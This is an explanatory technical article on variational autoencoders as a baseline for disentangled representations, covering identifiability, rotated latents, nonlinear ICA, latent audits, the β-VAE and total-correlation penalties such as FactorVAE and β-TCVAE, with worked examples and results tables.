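# Variational autoencoders as a baseline for disentangled representations, and their limits

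## Factors, latent variables and what a latent audit must establish

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses each item in a data set into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the item from that list. Researchers use VAEs to generate new data and to learn compact representations. From 2017 on, many also trained them in the hope that each number would track one underlying property of the data, such as the position or colour of an object in a picture, which would make the model easy to inspect. But many different lists rebuild the same data equally well, and most of them blend the properties.

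If a collection of face images varies in head angle (azimuth), skin brightness and hair length, each of these is a factor of variation, an underlying quantity that generated the data. An autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an image to a few numbers, and a decoder, which maps those numbers back to an image. Training adjusts both until the output resembles the input. The numbers are latent variables, or latents, which the model infers from the image and nobody observes directly. In a VAE, the encoder produces a probability distribution over the latents instead of a single value for each, and training keeps this distribution close to one chosen in advance, called the prior.

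The face example comes from *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019), which describes a representation as disentangled when each latent is sensitive to changes in one factor and relatively insensitive to changes in the others. A disentangled face model would have one latent for angle, one for brightness and one for hair length. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) points out that "disentangled" has no settled definition, but this one is precise enough to work with.

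### Rotating the latents of a face model

Suppose training has produced the ideal model, with latents a (angle), s (skin brightness) and h (hair length), each measured in standard deviations from the average face. Rolínek and colleagues multiply these three numbers by a 3D rotation matrix. The table gives the result and the values for one invented face with its head turned well to one side, fairly dark skin and long hair.

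| Latent | Ideal model | After the rotation | Example face, ideal | Example face, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | s | 0.25a + 0.75s − 0.61h | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| 3 | h | −0.61a + 0.61s + 0.50h | 1.5 | −1.1 |

Every latent is now a mixture of all three factors, but the decoder produces exactly the same images as before. The new encoder computes the old latents and multiplies them by the rotation matrix U. The new decoder multiplies its input by the transpose of U, which undoes the rotation, and then runs the old decoder. Because the old decoder receives the same input as before, no measure of reconstruction quality can distinguish the two models.

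The usual prior, a standard Gaussian, does not separate them either, because rotating it leaves it unchanged. Rolínek and colleagues prove that with such a prior, U affects neither the probability the model assigns to the data nor the idealised VAE training objective. (Practical VAEs restrict the encoder's distributions in a way that partly breaks this symmetry.) Rotations are the simplest case. Kumar and Poole (2020) point out in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* that any transformation that leaves the distribution of the latents unchanged also leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, even when it mixes the latents thoroughly.

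### Identifiability and its grades

Identifiability means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the answer. Hyvärinen and colleagues define a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters can never produce the same distribution of observations. They illustrate a failure with a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution and reports heads if the number is zero or more. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Only the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation affects the outcome, so no number of tosses will reveal the mean. A better estimation method cannot fix this, because the problem is in the model.

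Latent variables usually cannot be identified uniquely. For example, a set of photographs cannot determine whether hair length should be latent 1 or latent 3, or whether a turn to the left should count as positive. Theorists therefore prove identifiability "up to" a class of transformations, and a smaller class gives a stronger guarantee. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) formalises this class as an equivalence relation, under which all models that fit the data must be equivalent.

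| Identifiable up to | What this guarantees for the face model |
|---|---|
| any invertible map | The three latents together determine angle, brightness and hair length, but each may be any nonlinear blend of them |
| an invertible linear map | Each latent is a weighted sum of the three factors |
| a rotation | Each latent is a weighted sum, and distances between faces are correct |
| reordering and rescaling | Each latent follows one factor, in unknown order, direction and units |

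*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers both the weakest grade in this table, which it calls subspace identifiability, and the strongest, which it calls component-wise identifiability. In the strongest grade, "rescaling" may be any invertible function of a single factor. The proof of the weakest grade separates the latents, as a group, from noise that depends on them. To prove the strongest grade, in which each latent has one meaning, the paper also has to assume that the factors are independent and that their effects on the data are sparse.

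*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two claims about what the latents should agree with, which the literature on ICA has often treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that independent training runs, each reaching the best value of the training objective, yield the same latents up to the named transformations. Structural identifiability means that the latents match the true factors up to those transformations. Both definitions allow a tolerance, since trained networks rarely agree exactly.

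If ten training runs on the face images all returned the mixtures in the first table, the model would be statistically identifiable at the strongest grade, but it would still have no latent for hair length. Similarly, analysts who fit a straight line to a curved relationship will agree on the slope, given enough data, although no straight line produced the data. Nelson and colleagues prove that structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, and their examples show that the converse is false.

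Agreement between runs is also easier to measure, because it requires no knowledge of the true factors. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After the best reordering of the latents, the average distance between the two representations was 0.219 of the diameter of the latent space. The best rotation (with an overall change of scale) reduced this to 0.150, and the best linear map reduced it to 0.131. Some decrease is inevitable, because each comparison allows more freedom than the last. The figures still suggest that a good part of the disagreement between runs comes from the copies using different axes, but they don't show whether either copy's latents correspond to anything outside the model.

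### Independent component analysis, linear and nonlinear

Much of the theory of identifiable latents grew out of independent component analysis (ICA), the task of recovering independent sources from their mixtures. In the standard example, several people talk at once at a party, and several microphones each record a different blend of the voices. In linear ICA the observations are x = As, where s holds the sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. If the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the observations determine the sources up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit this result to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and, in its modern form, to Comon in 1994.

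The reason is that, by the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. An algorithm can therefore recover the sources by searching for the combinations of observations that look least Gaussian. Geometrically, two independent sources with uniform distributions fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards the middle. The coordinates are no longer independent, so the rotation can be detected from their dependence.

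Gaussian sources leave no such trace, because the density of independent Gaussians with equal variance depends only on the distance from the centre, and rotation preserves distance. Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. Means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely, and n variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to determine the n² entries of A. In the face model, if a, s and h are independent standard Gaussians, the three mixtures in the first table are also independent standard Gaussians, and no statistical test on the latents can tell which set is the real one. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that VAEs usually assume Gaussian latents and so have this old problem from factor analysis.

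Photographs are harder to handle, because pixels are not weighted sums of factors such as head angle and hair length. Nonlinear ICA replaces the matrix A with an arbitrary smooth invertible function, x = f(s). Independence then no longer suffices to identify the sources, even if they are non-Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; journal version 1999), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and gave a method for constructing families of them.

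The construction goes back to Darmois and is short. Take any two observed variables, say the brightness of two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Keep x₁ as the first "component". For the second, compute the conditional distribution function

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ given X₁ = x₁),

which is the percentile rank of the second pixel among all images that share the same value of the first. Percentile ranks are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so the new variable is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, g) passes every test of independence and has no particular connection with the factors that generated the images. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* draws the consequence: judged by independence alone, *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) observes, any observed variable could count as an independent component, which is absurd. With more than two variables the same step repeats, each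 variable ranked conditionally on all the earlier ones.

Gresele and colleagues describe a second construction, which again uses a rotation. It converts each source into a standard Gaussian through the source's own distribution function, rotates the result, and converts back. The new sources are still independent and have exactly the same distributions as the old ones, even if those were skewed, yet each is a nonlinear mixture of several originals. Knowing the true distribution of hair length in the population would therefore not help recover it. A 2018 impossibility theorem extended this argument to disentanglement. Proofs of recovery rely on conditions where the theorem does not apply, either restricting the mixing or using extra information such as time stamps or class labels.

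### What a latent audit infers

A latent audit inspects a model's latents to establish which factors they encode. The phrase is a description, not the established name of a method, but recent work includes audits of this kind. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) reports 134 audits of image generators from which developers had tried to remove particular concepts. It looks for traces of those concepts using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set.

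Auditors often infer that a factor is absent because a latent has a low value. This inference is sound in the ideal face model, where latent 3 is hair length and a low value means short hair. It fails in the rotated model, where latent 3 mixes several factors. The example face has hair 1.5 standard deviations longer than average, but its third latent is −1.1 because the turned head and dark skin lower the value. An auditor who had labelled latent 3 "hair length" would report short hair.

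A search across the whole data set can go wrong in a similar way. If the three factors are independent, hair length correlates with the rotated latents at 0.61, −0.61 and 0.50. An auditor who required a correlation of 0.7 before assigning a factor to a latent would conclude that the model does not encode hair length, even though 0.61 times latent 1, minus 0.61 times latent 2, plus 0.50 times latent 3 recovers it exactly. With a hundred latents, a rotation can spread one factor so evenly that its correlation with any single latent is no more than 0.1.

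Identifiability up to a linear map or a rotation is thus too weak for reading a single latent. The latents must be structurally identifiable up to reordering and a monotonic rescaling of each one. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that some nonlinear proofs recover each component only up to a function that need not be monotonic, and in the simplest models only its square. If h is hair length relative to the average, a latent equal to h² is low for hair of average length and high for very short or very long hair. Even a monotonic rescaling may reverse the sign, so that a low value means long hair. Inferring short hair from a low value therefore also requires some labelled images to show which latent is hair length, which end of its scale means short and how low a value must be to count.

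A linear grade is enough for other questions. For example, an auditor can check whether hair length is present anywhere in the latents by fitting a weighted sum of all of them to labelled images. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) also relies on this grade when it uses a latent-variable model to estimate the bias in a measurement. Its method needs latents that are correct up to an invertible linear map and a shift, and it does not interpret the individual coordinates.

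The training record cannot supply the missing guarantee. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (Hayashi, 2026) considers systems that treat regions of a VAE's latent space as discrete codes, with one rule for writing a code and another for reading it. It constructs two VAEs that share the same data, prior and rules, reconstruct every input perfectly, and have the same training objective value on every example. The written and read codes always agree in one VAE and never agree in the other. Only directly counting how often the codes match reveals this difference.

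Since the record does not settle the matter, an audit needs a baseline, which is a reference method or representation whose result a new one must exceed before the new result counts as evidence. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), an audit of language models that reason in latents instead of written words, credits a latent step with information about the output only if the step scores higher than a representation of the question alone. VAEs serve as the baseline for methods that claim to recover factors. They learn an encoder and a decoder from the same data but, in their standard form, have no proof of recovery, so a comparison can show what a method with a proof adds. They are also a demanding baseline, since VAE variants led the disentanglement benchmarks by 2019, according to Rolínek and colleagues.

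## 2013 to 2017: the variational autoencoder and the β-VAE

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, originally designed the VAE to fit models with hidden variables, or latents, to large data sets, so that they could generate new data and quickly infer the latents behind each item. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits and faces, but did not measure whether single latents followed single factors. The β-VAE of 2017 changed one number in the VAE's training objective so that the model could be used to separate factors.

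### Prior, decoder and encoder

A VAE is based on the assumption that each data item x, such as an image, was generated in two steps. First, a list of latents z is drawn from the prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, in which the latents are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then x is drawn from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. A neural network called the decoder computes p(x|z). For black-and-white images, it outputs the probability that each pixel is white.

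Training should make the observed images probable under the model. But the probability of an image is an average over all possible values of z, which can't be calculated exactly when the decoder is a neural network. Estimating it by drawing z at random from the prior is inefficient, because almost every draw would decode to some other image. The encoder narrows the search to values of z that could plausibly have produced the image. For each latent variable, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x).

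This Gaussian has a diagonal covariance matrix, so the latents for a given image vary independently around their means. Kingma and Welling call this a simplifying choice in a footnote, but the choice later became central to explanations of why a VAE's latents often line up with the factors.

To reconstruct an image, the VAE draws z from q(z|x) and passes it to the decoder. Training has to calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result, and a random draw seems to block that calculation. Kingma and Welling solved the problem by reparameterisation. They draw a noise value ε from a standard Gaussian and compute

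z = μ + σε.

If μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, then z = μ + σε = 0.8. With ε fixed, raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1, so ordinary gradient-based training can adjust the encoder and the decoder together. "Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes" reports that one draw of ε per image was enough in its experiments, as long as each training step used about 100 images.

### The ELBO and the price of a latent

The prior and the decoder together imply a true posterior p(z|x), the distribution of latents that could have produced image x. The encoder only approximates it. Kingma and Welling start from the identity

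log p(x) = ELBO + D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)),

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Because D is never negative, the ELBO (evidence lower bound) can never exceed the log probability of the image. Training maximises the ELBO, which has a form that a computer can evaluate:

ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

E[log p(x|z)] is the reconstruction term, the average log probability that the decoder assigns to the original image when z comes from the encoder. D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) is the KL term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image departs from the prior. With Gaussians on both sides it has a closed form, a sum over the latents:

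KL term = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 0.82 nats to the KL term, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds ½ (0 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0 nats. If a latent has these values for every image, it carries no information about the image, and the decoder receives only noise from it.

Because of the KL term, using the first latent increases the bound only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than 0.82 nats, which means making the original image about 2.3 times as probable. A latent that improves reconstruction by less than its KL term drifts back to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This fits Kingma and Welling's observation that giving their models more latents than necessary did not lead to overfitting, which they attributed to the regularising effect of the bound.

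### Raising the price with β

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a constant β:

objective = E[log p(x|z)] − β D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Setting β = 1 gives the plain VAE. At β = 4, the penalty for using the latent in the example rises from 0.82 to 3.27 nats, so using it improves the objective only if it makes the image more than about 26 times as probable.

This objective comes from a constrained problem, which is to reconstruct the data as well as possible while keeping the KL term below some limit ε. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the limit into a penalty weighted by β. A tighter limit corresponds to a larger β.

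Higgins et al. expected a higher β to separate the factors for two reasons. First, it limits the capacity of the latents, which should favour the most efficient code for the data, and if independent factors generated the data, an efficient code should represent them separately. Second, the latents are independent under the prior, so a stronger pull towards the prior should make the learned latents more independent.

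Higgins and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The second reason is the weaker one, because independent latents can still mix every factor, as in the rotated face model. Higgins and colleagues observe that ICA and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, produce independent components that generally do not match the factors. They write that alignment with factors people find intuitive is not guaranteed, although they found it very common.

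### Making and reading a latent traversal

Much of the evidence for β-VAEs consists of pictures called latent traversals. To make one, a researcher encodes a seed image and records the mean of each latent. The researcher then varies one latent in steps from −3 to 3, which covers almost all of the prior's probability, while keeping the others fixed. Decoding the latents at each step produces a row of images. If only the head angle changes along the row, the latent controls head angle, at least near that seed image. If nothing changes, the decoder does not use the latent.

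In the rotated face model, a traversal of latent 1 would turn the head by 4.5 standard deviations, brighten the skin by 1.5 and lengthen the hair by 3.7. An attentive viewer would notice that several properties change together, but could easily miss the change in brightness and label the latent "angle". A traversal also tests only the decoder. It shows how changing the latent affects the image, but not which properties of real images make the encoder change the latent.

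When the true factors are known, a researcher can check the encoder as well. Higgins and colleagues plotted the average value of each latent against the position, scale and rotation of the object in the image. In a β-VAE with β = 4, two latents followed horizontal and vertical position, one followed scale, and two followed rotation, apparently as its sine and cosine. They did not report a latent for shape. In the plain VAE, all but one of the latents encoded at least two factors.

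### Results on shapes, faces and chairs

Higgins and colleagues built a data set for that test, which later papers call dSprites. It contains 737,280 images of a white heart, oval or square on a black background, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Because the factors are known, they could score models by how accurately a simple linear classifier identifies the factor that pairs of images share. They also measured how well a linear classifier could predict the factors' values from the latents.

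| Representation of dSprites | Separation score | Average accuracy in predicting factor values |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.2% | 43.0% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% | 40.0% |
| PCA | 84.9% | 41.3% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% | 28.6% |
| Plain VAE | 61.6% | 21.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% | 20.4% |
| ICA | 42.0% | 30.5% |

DC-IGN is semi-supervised, meaning its training uses some information about the factors. InfoGAN needs no labels. It builds on generative adversarial networks, in which one network, the generator, produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. InfoGAN also requires that some of the generator's input variables be recoverable from the image.

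The β-VAE did as well as DC-IGN on the separation score without using labels, and far better than the plain VAE. In the second column, however, it leads PCA, a linear method, by less than two percentage points, and PCA predicted position better (about 60% against about 51%). The plain VAE did worse than PCA on both measures, so it was a weak baseline on this data set.

Each model was trained ten times and each copy was scored three times. The lower half of the thirty scores was then discarded to remove runs in which training had diverged, but this also removed runs that trained normally and separated the factors badly. The remaining scores therefore indicate what a β-VAE can achieve, but overstate what a single run is likely to give.

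Higgins and colleagues compared the face and chair traversals by eye, without scoring them. They took the InfoGAN and DC-IGN images from the papers that introduced those models.

| Data set | β | Plain VAE | InfoGAN | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D faces | 20 | Separated lighting and elevation, struggled with azimuth | Separated all three | Separated all three, with a wider range of azimuth |
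| 3D chairs | 5 | Mixed chair width with leg style | Found azimuth or width, but not both in one model | Separated azimuth, width and leg style |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 250 | Mixed azimuth with emotion and gender | Separated azimuth, emotion and hair style, and found sunglasses | Separated azimuth, emotion and hair style, and found skin colour and age/gender, but not sunglasses precisely |

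The values of β cannot be compared directly across data sets, because the reconstruction term sums over pixels and the KL term sums over latents. The β-VAE paper suggests multiplying β by the number of latents and dividing by the number of input values. This gives about 0.01 for dSprites, 0.04 for chairs, 0.16 for faces and 0.65 for CelebA. Even these corrected values differ by a factor of more than sixty, so a β that works on one data set is a poor guide to the value needed for another.

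How well the model separated the factors also depended on how densely the data covered them. When Higgins and colleagues removed images from dSprites so that neighbouring positions, sizes and rotations differed by more pixels, the score fell, and retuning the model did not restore it. The model still separated the factors well on a subset that kept the small steps but only about 55% of the images, which suggests that the larger gaps, rather than the loss of data, lowered the score.

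### Capacity, and the order in which factors enter

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains in more detail how β might separate factors. It treats each latent as a noisy channel from the encoder to the decoder. The encoder sends μ, the sampling step adds noise of size σ, and the decoder receives the sum. The average KL term is an upper bound on the information the channels carry per image.

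If a latent's means are spread out so that its values across the whole data set have the prior's standard deviation of 1, its average KL contribution is −ln σ. With σ = 0.5 this is 0.69 nats, or one bit, and each further halving of σ adds another bit. A large β penalises this precision heavily, so the distributions for different images overlap and the decoder sometimes receives a value that fits another image better. Reconstruction suffers least when images with neighbouring codes look alike, so a large β favours a smooth arrangement of the latents.

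Burgess and colleagues illustrated this with images of a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread the two factors over four latents, and at some points a small step in a latent made the dot jump or appear twice. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two latents, and the dot moved smoothly.

The paper acknowledges that smoothness alone doesn't determine the axes, since a rotated pair of position latents would be just as smooth. Its main hypothesis is that factors differ in how much they contribute to reconstruction. In dSprites, position matters most, because if the shape is a few pixels off, the decoder assigns the true image almost no probability. With very little capacity, the best policy is to encode only position. As capacity grows, encoding position more precisely improves reconstruction less and less, until encoding size improves it more. The best level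 of precision therefore differs between factors. An encoder with a diagonal covariance sets precision separately for each latent, so it can give two factors different precision only if they occupy different latents.

One experiment tested the predicted order by giving a model the true factors of dSprites and adding noise to each. Training determined how much noise each factor received under a set total capacity, which was raised from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model transmitted only the two position factors, in equal shares. It began to transmit size at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed correct position at 3.1 nats, size at 7.3, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. The experiment supports the claim about order, but it can't show that a VAE would discover the factors, because the model received them already separated.

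The same idea led to a new training schedule. Burgess and colleagues replaced the β penalty with a target capacity C:

objective = E[log p(x|z)] − γ |D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|.

A large γ (they used 1,000) keeps the KL term close to C, whether it starts above or below. For dSprites they raised C steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and for CelebA to 50 nats. The model should then encode the factors one at a time, each in its own latent, and the high final capacity should allow sharp reconstructions. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) named this method AnnealedVAE.

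On a coloured version of dSprites, the traversals changed position, size, shape, rotation and colour separately, and the authors found the reconstructions hard to tell from the originals. They reported no separation scores, so these results can only be judged by eye from the images. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) also used the schedule, and its results fit their explanation. It used images of two balls whose positions varied independently, and raised capacity to 12 nats. The model separated the two balls in most cases. The paper attributes this to their different sizes, since errors on the larger ball add more to the reconstruction loss and the latents therefore encode it first. By the same reasoning, the latents would encode two balls of equal size at the same time, and the schedule would not help separate them.

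The schedule requires choosing a final capacity and a rate of increase instead of β. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that such hand-set schedules are hard to control and may be harmful on some data sets. It instead uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, to increase capacity automatically.

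### The cost in reconstruction, and why the best β lies in between

Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, proved that a higher β never improves reconstruction if training finds the best model. The argument needs only two comparisons. Let R₁ and K₁ be the reconstruction and KL terms of the best model at β = 1, and R₄ and K₄ those of the best model at β = 4. Each model is at least as good as the other by its own objective:

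R₁ − K₁ ≥ R₄ − K₄ and R₄ − 4K₄ ≥ R₁ − 4K₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives K₁ ≥ K₄, so the higher β leaves no more information in the latents than the lower β does. Putting this back into the first inequality gives R₁ ≥ R₄. The same steps work for any two values of β. The ELBO is highest at β = 1, because training maximises it only at that value.

Raising β above 1 does not help reconstruction, but Higgins and colleagues found that sharp reconstructions often went with mixed latents. As β increased, separation first improved and then worsened. With a low β, the latents have so much capacity that nothing forces an efficient code. If β is very high, they have too little capacity for all the factors, so the model has to merge or drop some, starting with those that change few pixels. Models with more latents needed a higher β.

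Sikka and colleagues examined the middle of this range with a model simple enough to analyse. They studied the inference error, which is how far the encoder's distribution is from the correct posterior. If the decoder is fixed, the probability of the data is fixed too, so the error is smallest where the ELBO is largest, at β = 1. Another β can therefore reduce the error only through its effect on the decoder.

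The worked example combines two independent Gaussian sources linearly into 128 observed numbers, with added noise, and uses a linear encoder and decoder. The two sources affect the observations in almost the same way, so the data determine their sum much more precisely than the contribution of each. If one source was higher than estimated, the other was probably lower. The sources are therefore dependent given an observation, although they are independent in general, and an encoder with a diagonal covariance can't represent that dependence. Numerical solutions of the equations showed that the inference error fell and then rose as β increased. Neural networks trained on noisy mixtures of ten digit images showed the same pattern across 100 random starts.

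Inference error, however, does not measure how well the latents separate the sources. The sources here are Gaussian and, as in linear ICA, data from Gaussian sources cannot determine the axes. The model explains why raising β indefinitely must eventually make results worse, but it does not predict the β at which each latent follows a single factor.

Peychev, Veličković and Liò (2017), in *Quantifying the Effects of Enforcing Disentanglement on Variational Autoencoders*, varied β from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.2 on images of simple shapes and trained five models at each value. Disentanglement scores tended to rise with β over this range, but models with the same β differed widely. Even at β = 4, some had learned position axes that were rotated or curved, so a good value of β does not guarantee a good run. They then used the latents of other VAEs to classify handwritten digits. Accuracy jumped between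 β = 0 and β = 0.1 and declined as β rose further. The best β therefore depends on what the latents are used for.

### Learning β during training

Several later methods adjust β automatically. ControlVAE, for example, sets a target for the KL term and lets a feedback controller change β at every step, which again requires someone to choose the target. Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025), in *L-VAE*, instead make the weights of the two terms trainable, alongside the weights of the network. With R now standing for the reconstruction loss (lower is better) and K for the KL term, their loss is

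R/s₀² + K/s₁² + s₀² + s₁².

Without the last two terms, training could shrink the loss by making both s₀ and s₁ very large. The ratio s₀²/s₁² acts as β. For given values of R and K, setting the derivatives to zero gives s₀² = √R and s₁² = √K, so the learned β tends towards √(R/K). This β balances the sizes of the two losses, but the formula doesn't measure whether the latents separate factors.

The L-VAE paper compares its model with five other VAEs on dSprites and three sets of 3D scenes. The table gives the reconstruction loss, then the β-VAE separation score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

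| Data set | Plain VAE | β-VAE | L-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 12.5 / 0.91 | 25.0 / 0.97 (β = 2) | 21.1 / 0.97 (β = 1.39) |
| MPI3D | 11.2 / 0.70 | 15.3 / 0.67 (β = 2) | 10.8 / 0.71 (β = 1.05) |
| Falcor3D | 215.0 / 0.87 | 105.2 / 0.92 (β = 4) | 98.0 / 0.88 (β = 2.34) |
| Isaac3D | 13.4 / 0.75 | 17.1 / 0.78 (β = 2) | 13.0 / 0.76 (β = 0.95) |

L-VAE reconstructed better than the β-VAE on all four data sets. Its separation score was higher on one, equal on one and lower on two. According to the abstract, L-VAE was consistently best or second best across the disentanglement measures, but on Falcor3D it came third or lower on four of the six. The learned values are small, which may be the more useful finding. In a wider search, Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues also found that values of β below 1 sometimes gave better separation on MPI3D, contrary to the original advice to set β above 1.

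In the Falcor3D row, the plain VAE had twice the reconstruction loss of the β-VAE, which the proof by Sikka and colleagues rules out for models at their optimum. Differences in training must account for much of the gap, since the authors chose the batch size and the number of steps separately for each method.

In the L-VAE experiments, the stopping point for training was chosen by the separation score on held-out images, which requires knowing the true factors. The stopping point also affects the learned β, because s₀ and s₁ keep changing during training and their final ratio depends on when it ends. On dSprites the score was highest at about 50,000 steps and then declined. L-VAE removes the search over β, but choosing which model to keep still required labels in these experiments.

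## 2017 to 2018: penalties on dependence between latents

A higher β pushes the latents of a β-VAE towards independence, but it also removes information about the data from them. If β is too high, too little information remains to recover the factors. In late 2017 and early 2018, three research groups looked for a penalty that would reduce the dependence between latents without removing this information. Their methods were DIP-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE.

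### Three penalties inside the KL term

The KL term compares the encoder's distribution for one image with the prior. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, divide its average over all images into two parts:

average KL term = I(x; z) + D(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The VAE's KL penalty, averaged over the data set, is the sum of two parts. The first is I(x; z), the mutual information between images and latents, which measures how much a sample of the latents tells us about the image it was encoded from. The second is the distance between the prior and the aggregate posterior q(z), the distribution of latents obtained by encoding the whole data set. Reducing this distance encourages independence because the latents are independent under the prior. Reducing the mutual information only makes reconstruction worse. The β-VAE multiplies both parts by β.

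Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, go one step further. They add and subtract ln q(z) and the logarithm of the product of the single-latent distributions q(zⱼ), which gives

ln [q(z|x)/p(z)] = ln [q(z|x)/q(z)] + ln [q(z)/∏ q(zⱼ)] + Σ ln [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)].

The added terms cancel, so the two sides are equal as long as the prior treats the latents as independent. Averaging over images and draws of z turns the three terms into

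average KL term = I + T + M.

I is again the mutual information. T is the total correlation, which is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the latents and the product of their separate distributions. It is zero only if the latents are independent across the data set. M is the sum of how far each latent's separate distribution departs from its prior.

For example, suppose that two latents have a joint Gaussian distribution across the data set, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. Then

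T = −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = −½ ln 0.36 = 0.51 nats.

If the encoder's standard deviation σ is 0.4 for both latents on every image, each latent adds −ln 0.4 = 0.92 nats to the average KL term, for a total of 1.83 nats. M is zero because each latent alone matches the prior, so subtracting T = 0.51 leaves an information term I of 1.32 nats. A β-VAE with β = 4 multiplies all of these terms by 4, which gives a penalty of 7.33 nats, and I contributes 5.29 of them. Multiplying only T by 4 would give a total penalty of 3.37 nats, with I still contributing 1.32.

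### The objectives in one notation

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues both raise the penalty on T alone. DIP-VAE, which Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, had proposed a few months earlier, targets the whole distance between the aggregate posterior and the prior, T + M, but replaces it with a simpler penalty on a covariance matrix V. Each method subtracts something from the plain VAE's objective, the ELBO:

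| Method | Subtracted from the ELBO | Part of the KL term it targets |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | (β − 1)(I + T + M) | All three |
| FactorVAE | γT | T |
| β-TCVAE | (β − 1)T | T |
| DIP-VAE-I | a Σᵢ≠ⱼ Vᵢⱼ² + b Σᵢ (Vᵢᵢ − 1)², where V is the covariance of the encoder's means | T and M, approximately |
| DIP-VAE-II | The same expression, where V is the covariance of the sampled latents | T and M, approximately |

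FactorVAE with γ = 5 and β-TCVAE with β = 6 therefore have the same objective, and differ only in how they estimate T.

Chen and colleagues also tried removing the penalty on I and found no significant difference in performance. The ordinary VAE penalty on information thus seems harmless in their experiments, and the damage in a β-VAE comes from multiplying that penalty by β.

### How each method computes its penalty

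Total correlation depends on the density q(z), which is the average of one Gaussian per training image. The dSprites data set has 737,280 images, so q(z) has too many Gaussians to evaluate at every training step.

Kim and Mnih avoid the density by training a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish real latents from shuffled ones. The real latents come from encoding a batch of images. To make the shuffled ones, the algorithm permutes each latent separately across the batch, so that a shuffled sample might combine latent 1 from one image with latent 2 from another. This preserves the distribution of each latent but destroys any dependence between them. If r(z) is the discriminator's probability that z is real, then

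T ≈ average over real latents of ln [r(z)/(1 − r(z))].

In the example with correlation 0.8, a perfect discriminator would assign a 72% probability of being real to the point (1, 1), where the latents agree, and 3% to (1, −1). The natural logarithm of the odds that a point is real, averaged over real latents, is 0.51, which is the total correlation.

Training alternates between the VAE and the discriminator. Generative adversarial networks train in a similar way and are often unstable, but Kim and Mnih found that batches of 64 images were enough for stable training with ten latents. They attribute this to the small number of dimensions, in which the real and shuffled latents overlap. The discriminator consistently underestimated the true total correlation, but its estimate was still useful for training, because the true value fell during training and fell further with a larger γ.

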